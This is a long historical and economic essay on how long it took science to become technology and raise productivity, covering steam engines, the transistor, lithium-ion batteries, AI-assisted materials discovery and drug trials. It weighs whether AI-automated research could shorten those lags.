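Science clearly came before the laser, the transistor and nuclear fission. For steam power, much of the order was reversed. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency in the 1760s. In 1824, when steam engines had been pumping water from mines for a century, Sadi Carnot tried to explain them and published the first general theory of how heat engines produce work. Physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

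Newcomen's engine condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated atmospheric pressure in the 1640s, so the lag from that discovery to the invention was about 70 years. Measured from Carnot's theory, the lag is minus 112 years, because the theory came after the engine.

Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food in sealed, heated containers in 1810, about half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause spoilage. Ramberg notes that Pasteur's work on spoilage and fermentation produced pasteurisation and also led him to the germ theory of disease. The laser also became a scientific instrument. In 1985 Steven Chu and his colleagues used laser light to slow down atoms, and Chu shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1997.

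Patent studies miss almost all of this influence of technology on science. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes that scientific papers rarely cite patents, so a citation database records inventors' use of science but very little of scientists' use of inventions. An average lag calculated from such a database can't include a negative lag like that of steam, where the technology came before the science.

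A single figure for the lag from science to technology therefore applies only to inventions that had to wait for a particular discovery. Newcomen built his steam engine before thermodynamics existed, and an earlier theory of heat might not have helped him build it sooner. Faster ways of building and testing engines might have, so it matters whether AI that automates science can also do that practical work.

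## From quantum mechanics to the semiconductor economy

The inventors of the transistor relied on quantum mechanics, whereas Newcomen could build a steam engine without a theory of heat. A transistor is a small switch and amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal. It led to the integrated circuit, the microprocessor and cheap computers, and economists eventually found the effect of computers in American productivity figures. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, and productivity growth picked up around 1995, so the whole lag was about 70 years.

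### What band theory explained

By 1900 experimenters knew that semiconductors conduct electricity better when warm, whereas metals conduct worse, and that some semiconductors pass current more easily in one direction than in the other. Early radio listeners used this one-way conduction, or rectification, to detect signals with a "cat's whisker", a fine wire touching a crystal. Nobody could yet explain these properties. As late as 1931 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called work on semiconductors "a filthy mess", according to the Computer History Museum's *1931*.

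That year Alan Wilson, a Cambridge physicist working in Leipzig, published a theory of semiconductors. Felix Bloch had applied quantum mechanics to the electrons in a crystal in 1928, mainly to understand metals, and Wilson extended his approach. In a single atom, an electron can have only certain energies. In a crystal these energies spread into bands, separated by gaps, which are ranges of energy that no electron can have. A completely full band carries no current, because the movements of its electrons cancel out. Metals have a partly filled band, so current flows easily. In a cold, pure semiconductor the highest occupied band is full, but the gap above it is narrow enough for heat to lift some electrons into the next band. Each of these electrons leaves a vacancy, or hole, that behaves like a positive charge. Both the electrons and the holes can carry current.

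The number of these carriers in a pure crystal is roughly proportional to

e^(−E / 2kT)

where E is the width of the gap, T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. A warmer crystal has more carriers and so conducts better. The gap is 1.1 electronvolts in silicon and 0.67 in germanium, according to Ross, in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*. At room temperature, the formula therefore gives pure germanium about 4,000 times as many carriers as pure silicon. Engineers later preferred silicon for this reason, because germanium devices leaked current when they should have blocked it.

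Wilson attributed the behaviour of real semiconductors to impurities. A trace of phosphorus, whose atoms have one more outer electron than silicon atoms, produces n-type silicon, in which most carriers are electrons. A trace of boron, whose atoms have one fewer, produces p-type silicon, in which most carriers are holes. Physicists call the scarcer carriers in each material minority carriers.

The theory showed inventors why they should control impurities but not how. It described the inside of a perfect crystal, so it helped little with surfaces, and it had no bearing on cheap manufacture. At first it did not even explain rectification. Wilson's 1932 explanation was wrong, and three physicists independently found a satisfactory one in 1938.

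The idea of a semiconductor amplifier predated the theory. In 1925 Julius Lilienfeld proposed a device in which an external electric field would control the current in the material. Ross, a former president of Bell Labs, writes that every attempt to build one failed.

### Purer crystals for wartime radar

The purer crystals came from work on radar during the Second World War. Radar sets that used wavelengths of a few centimetres had to convert the returning signal to a lower frequency, and vacuum tubes were too noisy and unstable to do this well. Cat's whisker diodes worked better but were unpredictable. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who took part in the research, recalls in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* (1995) that operators carried several diodes and tried them until one worked. Much of the trouble came from the silicon, a crude grade that steelmakers added to molten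 metal.

Seitz was then advising the pigments department of the chemical company Du Pont on how to make a non-toxic white paint. The department also took on the silicon problem and found a way to make silicon with only about one part in 100,000 of significant impurities. Karl Lark-Horovitz and his colleagues at Purdue University concentrated on germanium. Companies made millions of diodes for Allied radar. According to the Computer History Museum's *1941*, Walter Brattain of Bell Labs built the first transistor on a slab of Purdue's germanium.

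The wartime silicon was good enough for diodes but not for later transistors, because minority carriers disappeared in it too quickly. Du Pont chose not to refine it further and did not become a major supplier to the transistor industry.

### How far theory guided Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Its research director, Mervin Kelly, expected slow relays and short-lived vacuum tubes to hold back the network, and in 1945 he set up a group to study semiconductors. In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), the economist Richard Nelson reconstructed the group's work from published accounts, laboratory records and conversations with Bell scientists. The wider solid-state programme cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors.

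William Shockley, who helped lead the group, extended Wilson's theory and calculated that an amplifier like Lilienfeld's should work. In experiments, the effect was sometimes in the wrong direction and otherwise about a thousandth of the predicted size. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. While testing this idea with metal contacts on germanium, he and Brattain found on 16 December 1947 that they could amplify a signal. Their device, the point-contact transistor, did not work by the field effect.

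The explanation involved minority carriers, which physicists had almost ignored. One contact was injecting holes into n-type germanium, and the holes increased the current at the other contact. By the end of January 1948 Shockley had used this insight to design the junction transistor, a thin layer of one type of semiconductor between two layers of the other. A signal across one junction controls how many carriers cross the thin layer. Nelson wrote of this device that "the theory was the invention". Shockley's colleagues learned to grow single crystals of germanium and made a junction transistor in April 1950.

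Theory contributed less to the first transistor. It helped persuade managers that semiconductors were worth studying, but it led Shockley to a design that failed, and the working device came as a surprise. The project's early reports did not mention amplifiers. Nelson admitted that his account made events look neater than they were, and it covers only one case. Still, he established that by the mid-1930s a well-known paper contained most of what physicists needed to understand semiconductors, and that nearly all physicists had missed some of the essential points.

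Part of the 16-year gap between Wilson's theory and the transistor therefore arose because physicists hadn't worked out the implications of what they already knew. More people working through the theory, or AI systems doing so, might have noticed the importance of minority carriers sooner, but they would still have needed pure germanium to build the device. Once the germanium existed, others were also close to inventing the transistor. Seitz heard from Bardeen that when he and Brattain visited Purdue, while their invention was still secret, Lark-Horovitz asked them whether they had any ideas for making a similar amplifier. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) repeats an army official's later recollection that the Purdue group had probably been six months away from a transistor.

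### From hand-made devices to microprocessors

Technicians built the first transistors by hand, and Nelson reports that slamming a door could change how one performed. Bell Labs spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap than it had on the research that produced them. Ross counts five years for the scientific phase, which ended in 1950, and about eight for the engineering that followed.

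Silicon was hard to purify because it melts at 1,415 °C, nearly 500 degrees above germanium, and reacts with the quartz crucibles that engineers used for germanium. In 1953 Henry Theuerer of Bell Labs avoided the crucible by melting a narrow zone of an upright silicon rod, where surface tension held the liquid in place. Impurities tend to stay in the liquid, so moving the molten zone along the rod carried them towards one end. Texas Instruments made the first silicon transistor in 1954.

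Early junction transistors were slow because carriers took too long to cross the middle layer. The crossing time rises with the square of the layer's thickness. Manufacturers could make layers as thin as 10 micrometres, which allowed frequencies of nearly 10 megahertz. In 1954 Charles Lee made a layer about one micrometre thick by letting impurities diffuse into germanium from its surface, and the resulting transistor worked at up to 500 megahertz.

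Making transistors reliable took much longer. Surface moisture altered their behaviour, so companies had to seal each one in a package borrowed from vacuum-tube manufacture. The solution grew out of a 1955 discovery at Bell Labs that a thin layer of silicon dioxide stops some impurities from entering silicon. Engineers could etch windows in the oxide to control where the impurities went. In late 1957 or early 1958, Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor proposed leaving the oxide in place afterwards to protect the junctions. He published this planar process in 1960, but engineers did not make the oxide layers dependable until about 1966.

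Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts several components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild made a major contribution to it, and the first commercial circuits appeared in 1961. Manufacturers could now make many connected transistors at once:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a slice of silicon ÷ number of working transistors on it

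Halving the length and width of each transistor lets four times as many fit on a slice of silicon. The cost per transistor then falls unless processing becomes four times as expensive or many more of the transistors fail. In 1971 Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004, which put a computer's central processor on one chip with about 2,300 transistors. Because customers could program it, one design could serve many purposes.

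### Military buyers and open licences

The first transistors cost too much for most civilian uses. By 1952 manufacturers had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors and sold them mainly to the armed forces, according to History of Computer Communications. By 1953 the US Department of Defense was paying for pilot production lines at five companies. Hearing aids were the only early consumer product, because users saved enough on batteries to justify the price, according to Invention and Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*. The first all-transistor radio went on sale in 1954. Transistor sales grew about 72% a year, from 1.3 million in 1954 to 850 million in 1966, based on figures from Invention and Technology. Yet Nelson found that around 1960 vacuum tube sales were still worth about twice as much as transistor sales.

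Government purchases mattered again for the integrated circuit. Mowery gives the size of the American market and the government's share of it, from which the value of each group's purchases follows:

| Year | Total sales | Government share | Government purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | $0 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million | $36 million |
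| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million | $264 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million | $963 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million | $1,872 million |

The government's share fell quickly because civilian demand grew faster than government purchases, which rose until at least 1974. Mowery argues that military orders created the civilian market by giving manufacturers enough production experience to cut their costs. The prospect of such orders also led Texas Instruments to develop the integrated circuit largely with its own money. To guard against delays, the military required that a second company be able to make each component, so rivals had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge.

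AT&T spread the technology too, partly because the government had sued it in 1949 for abusing its market power. From 1952 it licensed its transistor patents to companies for an advance of $25,000 against royalties, and ran courses teaching them how to make transistors. Kilby learned the technology on one of these courses. Sony bought a licence in 1953 and sold more than 1.5 million units of the pocket radio it introduced in 1957.

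*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measures the effect of licensing by comparing 72 of the transistor patents with similar patents from other companies. After 1952, citations to the transistor patents by later inventors rose by about 135% of the average citation rate for the comparison patents. When a 1956 legal settlement made Bell's other patents free to use, the equivalent increase for them was only about 17%. The settlement also ended royalties on the transistor patents, but citations to them did not rise further, so access seems to have mattered more than price.

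The comparison is imperfect because few patents of the time resembled the transistor's. Nagler and colleagues also could not tell whether licensing produced additional inventions or only made them happen sooner. Either effect would matter here, because even making an invention happen sooner shortens the lag.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity revival

Sixteen years after the first microprocessor, Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* (12 July 1987): "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. One explanation reviewed in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) is that computers were a small share of output and of the capital stock, so they were not everywhere in an economic sense.

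Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, tested this explanation with Solow's own method of dividing growth among its sources, but separated computers from other capital. Computers contribute to growth by their share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of the stock of computers. This share can't be observed directly, so they estimated it from what computers must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn about 68% of its value in a year to cover a 4% net return, 30% depreciation and a 34% fall in the price of computers relative to other goods. If a country's computers are worth 1% of its annual output and earn 68%, their income share is 0.68%. Even if the stock then grows by 30% in a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth.

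Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to the growth of American business output from 1974 to 1995, when output grew by around 3% a year. Investment in computers, adjusted for quality, then more than quadrupled. Output per hour grew by about 2.75% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, nearly double its average over the previous 25 years. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the rise in productivity growth from the first half of the 1990s to the second to information technology, counting both its use across the economy and greater efficiency in making computers and chips.

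If Oliner and Sichel are right, computers had little effect before 1995 mainly because firms did not yet own enough of them. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a growing consensus that falling prices for information technology were the key to the revival. On this view, much of the delay after 1971 was the time engineers and manufacturers took to make computing cheap. Other economists, including Paul David, put more weight on the time firms took to reorganise. Oliner and Sichel's method cannot settle the question because it assumes that every kind of capital earns the same net return. If firms used their computers badly in the 1980s, the method would still attribute a normal return to those computers, and the loss would appear elsewhere in the accounts.

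Productivity kept growing quickly after 2000, even though information technology contributed less to it than in the late 1990s. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh extended the accounting to 2006 in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). They found that output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.7% from 1995 to 2000 and 2.5% from 2000 to 2006. Information technology contributed about 0.7, 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points of that growth in the three periods.

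The revival ended around 2004. Output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). The earlier gain remained after growth slowed. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

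### How the 70 years divide

Research in the narrow sense, up to the first transistor, took 21 of the 69 years from 1926 to 1995. The other 48 years fit the objection from historical lags, that most of the delay occurs outside research. Karnofsky's broader definition of research includes developing manufacturing processes, so most of the technical work up to the microprocessor in 1971 would also count, and only the last 24 years would be mainly adoption. Engineers were still making computers cheaper during those years. The labels below give the main kind of work in each interval, but the kinds overlapped throughout.

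| Interval | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics (1926) to Wilson's band theory (1931) | 5 | Science |
| Band theory to the point-contact transistor (1947) | 16 | Science, and wartime engineering of purer crystals |
| Point-contact transistor to a reliable junction transistor (1951) | 4 | Science and engineering |
| Junction transistor to the integrated circuit (1958) | 7 | Engineering and early manufacture |
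| Integrated circuit to its first sale (1961) | 3 | Manufacture, including the planar process |
| First sale to the microprocessor (1971) | 10 | Engineering, manufacture and adoption, at first by the military |
| Microprocessor to the productivity revival (1995) | 24 | Adoption, with continued engineering and manufacture |

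## Lithium-ion batteries and the slow scale-up of new materials

The lithium-ion battery depended on the development of one new material after another, much as the transistor had depended on purer crystals. A rechargeable lithium cell worked in the laboratory by 1976, the first lithium-ion product went on sale in 1991, and mass-market electric cars followed from about 2010. Chemists and engineers spent much of that time finding materials that worked together safely, then learning to make them cheaply.

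### From Whittingham's cell to the electric car

A battery has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a substance that carries ions (charged atoms) but not electrons. When the battery discharges, electrons flow from the negative electrode (anode) through the outside circuit to the positive electrode (cathode). Ions cross the electrolyte to balance the charge, and charging reverses both flows. Lithium is the lightest metal and gives up electrons very easily, so it provides a high voltage for little weight. But it reacts with water, which rules out most ordinary electrolytes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), a doctoral student named William Harris described a promising alternative in 1958, a family of carbonate solvents that batteries still use.

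The cathode has to absorb and release lithium many times without breaking down. In 1965 Walter Rüdorff showed that titanium disulphide, a layered crystal, can hold lithium between its layers, an effect called intercalation. Stanley Whittingham, working with the oil company Exxon, proposed using such materials in batteries in 1973 and demonstrated a rechargeable 2.5-volt cell in 1976. One small test cell survived 1,100 light charge-discharge cycles.

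Whittingham's battery lacked a safe anode. Its metallic lithium anode grew needles, called dendrites, as the battery was repeatedly recharged. A dendrite could pierce the barrier between the electrodes, short-circuit the battery and start a fire. One of the electrolyte's salts also proved unstable, and lithium deposited less well with the replacement. Exxon built cells of up to 45 watt-hours, but nobody could stop the dendrites from forming, and commercial development largely ended.

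Other chemists proposed replacing the metallic lithium anode with one that stored ions, as the cathode did. This would lower the cell's voltage, so the cathode needed a higher voltage to compensate. John Goodenough at Oxford reasoned that an oxide would provide a higher voltage than a sulphide. In 1979 and 1980 his group showed that lithium cobalt oxide reached 4 to 5 volts against metallic lithium.

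The battery still lacked a suitable anode. Graphite could store lithium, but electrolyte molecules entered with it and split the graphite. In 1985 Akira Yoshino's group at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei found that certain grades of petroleum coke, a carbon-rich product of oil refining, did not split. Yoshino paired the coke with Goodenough's cathode and tested the cells by dropping a weight on them by remote control. They did not burn or explode, while cells with metallic lithium reacted more violently.

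Sony started selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. To make them in quantity, it had to coat long strips of metal foil evenly with electrode material, and it could adapt the machinery and skills it used to coat magnetic tape. Its own portable electronics, such as camcorders, provided a first market because their buyers would pay extra for a lighter battery.

Around the same time, researchers found that ethylene carbonate, a solvent most had disregarded because of its high melting point, forms a protective film on graphite. Batteries with graphite anodes soon stored about 400 watt-hours per litre, twice as much as the first product. The solvent was already known, so automated testing of many combinations might have found this years earlier.

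Cars needed far more cells at a far lower price. Nissan introduced the Leaf in 2010 and Tesla introduced the Model 3 in 2017, though countries adopted electric cars at very different speeds. The battery's lag from invention to commercial introduction was 6 years, counting from Yoshino's cell, the first working example of the modern design. The lag was 15 years from Whittingham's cell and 26 years from Rüdorff's discovery.

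### Why a material that works in grams can fail in a factory

A chemist can show that a material works with one gram of it and a few handmade cells, but a factory has to make millions of nearly identical cells at a price customers will pay. Some of the delay is thinking time, because engineers have to work out what is wrong. Some is physical time, because tests and chemical processes take time to finish, and some comes from capital, because somebody has to pay for mines, machines and buildings.

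Keeping contaminants out of battery cells takes both thought and capital. Traces of water react with the usual electrolyte salt to form an acid that damages the cell, and a stray metal particle can cause a short circuit. In 2006, 15 years after the first product, computer makers recalled millions of laptop batteries containing Sony cells because of such particles. Engineers have to trace the contamination, and manufacturers then have to pay for dry rooms and cleaner machinery. Software can help engineers trace it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes*, describes a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that predicts which compounds, including unwanted impurities, will appear when certain solids react under heat.

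Yield is the share of output good enough to sell, and losses compound from step to step. In a 20-step process, 82% of the output is good if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only 36% is good if each succeeds 95% of the time. Finding the cause of a fault takes thought, but many faults appear only when the production line runs, so the time needed to run the line also limits how fast yield can improve.

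Lifetime testing is slow mainly because batteries take time to cycle and age. A car battery charged every day goes through 3,650 cycles in ten years. At two hours per cycle, running that many takes ten months of continuous testing. Batteries also age when idle. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, but they then need evidence that a hot battery fails in the same way as one at normal temperature. An AI system might predict a battery's life from its first few weeks, but engineers would want to check those predictions against batteries that had aged for years.

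Safety qualification has a similar limit because dangerous faults are rare. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than one cell in a million will catch fire. If the true rate is p, the chance that n cells all pass is

(1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, this chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 3 million. The manufacturer would therefore have to test about 3 million cells without a fire to be 95% confident that p is no higher than this, which is too many for a laboratory sample. Manufacturers instead crush, pierce and overheat smaller numbers of cells, and learn from batteries already in use. Better theory can improve these tests, but collecting experience with large numbers of batteries still takes time.

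How quickly supply chains can grow depends on capital and the time that physical work takes. Most cobalt is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so a higher cobalt price alone may not lead companies to open more mines. Intellectual work can reduce the need for cobalt. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) describes how manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt in cathodes with nickel, manganese and aluminium.

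Plant construction depends mainly on capital, and then on building time. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that a typical plant in the early 2010s could make 120 million small cylindrical cells a year. Each cell stored about 11 watt-hours, so a car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery would need about 5,400 cells, and the plant could supply only about 22,000 such cars a year. Tesla and its partner Panasonic began building a much larger plant in Nevada in 2014 and started making cells there in January 2017.

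Better thinking can shorten even the physical stages by reducing failed attempts. If engineers need ten six-month rounds of testing, they spend five years. AI that chose better designs might cut this to three rounds, or 18 months, but each round would still take six months unless someone also found a faster test.

### The learning curve

After a product reaches the market, its cost often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The usual formula is

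C(x) = C₁ × (x / x₁)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, and C(x) is the cost per unit at that point. C₁ is the cost when cumulative output was x₁, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. The percentage fall with each doubling, called the learning rate, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Suppose batteries cost $1,000 per kilowatt-hour when manufacturers have made 1 gigawatt-hour in total. The cost falls to $800 after 2 gigawatt-hours, $640 after 4 and about $107 after 1,024, which is ten doublings. Those doublings take ten years if total output doubles every year, and 30 years if it doubles every three. Estimating a lag from the formula therefore also requires a forecast of how fast factories and sales will grow.

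Small differences in the learning rate greatly change the cumulative output needed to reach a given price. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that earlier estimates for lithium-ion batteries ranged from 14% to 30%. In the example above, reaching $100 would take about 88 gigawatt-hours of cumulative output at 30%, about 1,280 at 20%, and about 39,000 at 14%.

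To get a better estimate, Ziegler and Trancik collected 25 series of prices and costs and combined the most reliable ones. After adjusting for inflation, they found that cell prices per kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97% since 1991, and by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. The learning rate was 20% for all types of cell and 24% for cylindrical ones. Cells also came to store more energy for their size, and when Ziegler and Trancik counted this as part of what customers were buying, the average annual fall was 17%.

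Battery prices correlated about equally well with the year, cumulative output and the cumulative number of patents, because all three rose together. A learning curve therefore does not show that making more batteries caused the price to fall. The cause matters for forecasts about AI because automating research could bring cost reductions forward if they come mainly from research, but faster research cannot replace practice in factories if that practice is the main cause.

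In a 2021 study, Ziegler and colleagues built an equation for the cost of one common type of cylindrical lithium-ion cell. The equation included the amount and price of each material, the yields and the size of the plant. They used it to calculate how much changes in each variable had contributed to the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

| | 1995–2000 | 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
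| Estimated cost per kilowatt-hour (2018 dollars) | $810 | $210 |
| Charge stored by the cathode of one cell | 1.7 amp-hours | 3.1 amp-hours |
| Price of the main cathode material | $87 per kg | $40 per kg |
| Cathode material that ended up in cells | 89% | 92% |
| Annual output of a typical plant | 27 million cells | 120 million cells |

The largest contribution, 38% of the fall, came from packing more charge into the same size of cell, which spread the cost of the casing and the factory over more energy. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18%. Ziegler and colleagues also divided the fall by source, attributing about 54% to research and development, 30% to larger-scale production and purchasing, and only 2% to practice on the production line. The remaining 14% came from other causes or changes they could not separate. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the largest source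 of savings after the batteries went on sale.

This finding weakens the claim that most of the delay lies outside research, because some of the wait for cheap batteries after 1991 was a wait for further research. But the 54% includes laboratory experiments and trial production lines, so thinking alone does not account for all of it. The figure also depends on judgement, since Ziegler and colleagues divided the fall in cathode prices equally among research, scale and other causes, though research remained the largest contributor in nearly all the alternatives they tried. Their data end in 2015, before the largest car-battery plants opened. In solar panels, research contributed most from 1980 to 2001, but scale later became the largest contributor, and batteries may have followed the same pattern.

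### Iron phosphate and perovskites

Goodenough's group described another cathode material, lithium iron phosphate, in 1997. It gives a lower voltage than lithium cobalt oxide but is very stable, charges quickly and contains no cobalt. But it conducts electricity poorly, so chemists had to make its particles smaller and coat them with carbon. Manufacturers were selling it in power-tool batteries by about 2006, and Tesla began using it in cars made in China in 2020. The material took about nine years to reach the market, even though battery factories already existed, and 23 years to reach one of the best-selling electric cars.

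Perovskites, a family of crystals with a shared structure, improved much faster in the laboratory. The first perovskite solar cell, in 2009, converted about 4% of light into electricity. Within about ten years the best small cells exceeded 25%, a level that silicon had taken more than four decades to reach. The British company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels, which combine perovskite with silicon, in 2024. Durability is the main obstacle. Heat, moisture and light damage perovskites, but buyers expect panels to last 25 years or more, and perovskite cells are too new to have been tested outdoors for that long.

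AI can find candidates much faster than engineers can run such tests. *Graph Neural Networks Accelerate the Search for High-Efficiency Solar Cell Materials* (Chandrashekar, 2026) reports that researchers used AI to analyse more than 438,000 crystals and identified several perovskites, especially vanadium compounds, as strong candidates for solar cells. Their high efficiency is still theoretical.

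### AI-proposed materials in 2026

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. Here "stable" means that, according to calculations, the crystal should not break down into other compounds, not that anyone knows how to make it or has a use for it. Researchers who examined a sample had yet to find "any strikingly novel compounds", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The Stack quotes their objection that many of the 380,000 had structures already listed in the main database of inorganic crystals. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials". A compound with a familiar structure can still be useful. Lithium iron phosphate, which occurs naturally as a mineral, became an important battery material.

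Making the predicted compounds has proved harder than predicting them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Other scientists questioned whether A-Lab had really made the reported compounds, because an X-ray pattern that seems to show a new crystal can come from a mixture of known ones. The team checked the patterns by hand, and its *Author Correction* confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and described the other four as inconclusive. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction system, not necessarily new to science.

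Other searches have produced very few crystals. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes one team that narrowed an AI system's predictions to six compounds and reported one new crystal. A year later, another team searching the same class of oxides found two.

In 2026 a start-up, Discovered Materials, measured the same gap between prediction and synthesis with a test called *Material Discovery Bench*. Seven AI models searched for insulating materials that could carry heat out of computer chips, and proposed more than 500 that were previously unknown and passed computer checks. The models also had to give a recipe for making each one. An AI grader calibrated by human experts judged only one recipe plausible, and the company was still trying to make that material. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that AI needs to be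 combined with chemical knowledge because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

Companies have begun to move AI-proposed materials towards the market. CuspAI, a start-up in Cambridge, raised $450 million in July 2026. In its best-known project, it narrowed 300 trillion possible structures for removing PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, to about 20 candidates, according to eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026). The chemical company Kemira is developing them further, but eWeek notes that the project has not yet established how durable they are, how much they cost to manufacture or how well they work in a treatment plant.

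Orbital Industries may be closer to a sale. It used AI to screen hundreds of thousands of candidates for a liquid that could cool computer chips, and has made a family of the molecules. In *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Godwin, says that developing such a fluid would normally take ten years and $100 million, and that Orbital did it in months for far less. He expects it to ship in 2027 and to be the first AI-designed molecule on the market in any industry, which implies that none had reached the market by May 2026. By then, Orbital had found a manufacturer, but chip companies were still testing the fluid.

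## Drug development and the time spent testing in people

Drug companies, like battery makers, have to wait for test results before they can sell a new product, but their most important tests are in people. Testing a drug in people and winning approval takes about ten years, roughly twice as long as finding the drug and testing it in animals.

### From target to approval

Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target and modify the best ones until they have a candidate that reaches the right part of the body and seems safe. They then test the candidate in animals, mainly to look for harmful effects and choose a safe first dose for people.

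Human trials have three phases. In Phase 1, doctors check safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they give the drug to a larger number of patients, sometimes a few hundred, and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

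In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each step of drug development. Their cost estimates cover a single project and exclude spending on other projects that failed.

| Step | Time | Projects that succeed | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4.5 years | 51% | $14 million |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 year | 69% | $5 million |
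| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | $15 million |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | $40 million |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | $150 million |
| Application and approval | 1.5 years | 91% | $40 million |

Multiplying the success rates gives a project about a 4% chance of approval, so a company has to start about 24 projects for each new drug. Paul and colleagues estimated that each approved drug cost about $870 million, including the cost of failed projects. The figure rose to about $1.8 billion when they added the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting.

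Clinical development now takes longer than the 8 years in the table. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, measured 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

Drugs also fail more often. The table implies that 12% of drugs entering Phase 1 will win approval. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports an approval rate of 10.4% in 2014 and 6.7% more recently. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the rate at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Just over half of the drugs that fail in Phases 2 and 3 do so because they don't work well enough, and more than a quarter because of safety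 problems.

Estimates of the cost per new drug vary even more, partly because some exclude failed projects or the cost of capital. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million and a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion.

### Why trials take years

The length of a trial is roughly

set-up time + (number of patients ÷ patients recruited per month) + treatment time for the last patient + time for analysis

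The number of patients depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If they compare the average result in two equal groups and want a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual statistical threshold, each group needs about

n = 21 × (σ / Δ)²

patients. Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from patient to patient, and Δ is the difference the drug makes. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients.

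Drugs for slow diseases need long trials because their effect takes time to grow. Suppose patients with a lung disease lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year, and a drug halves that loss. Treated and untreated patients will differ by 100 millilitres after a year, but by only 23 after 12 weeks. If results vary as much between patients at 12 weeks as at one year, the 12-week trial would need about 19 times as many patients to detect the difference as reliably. Recruiting the extra patients could easily take longer than the 40 weeks saved.

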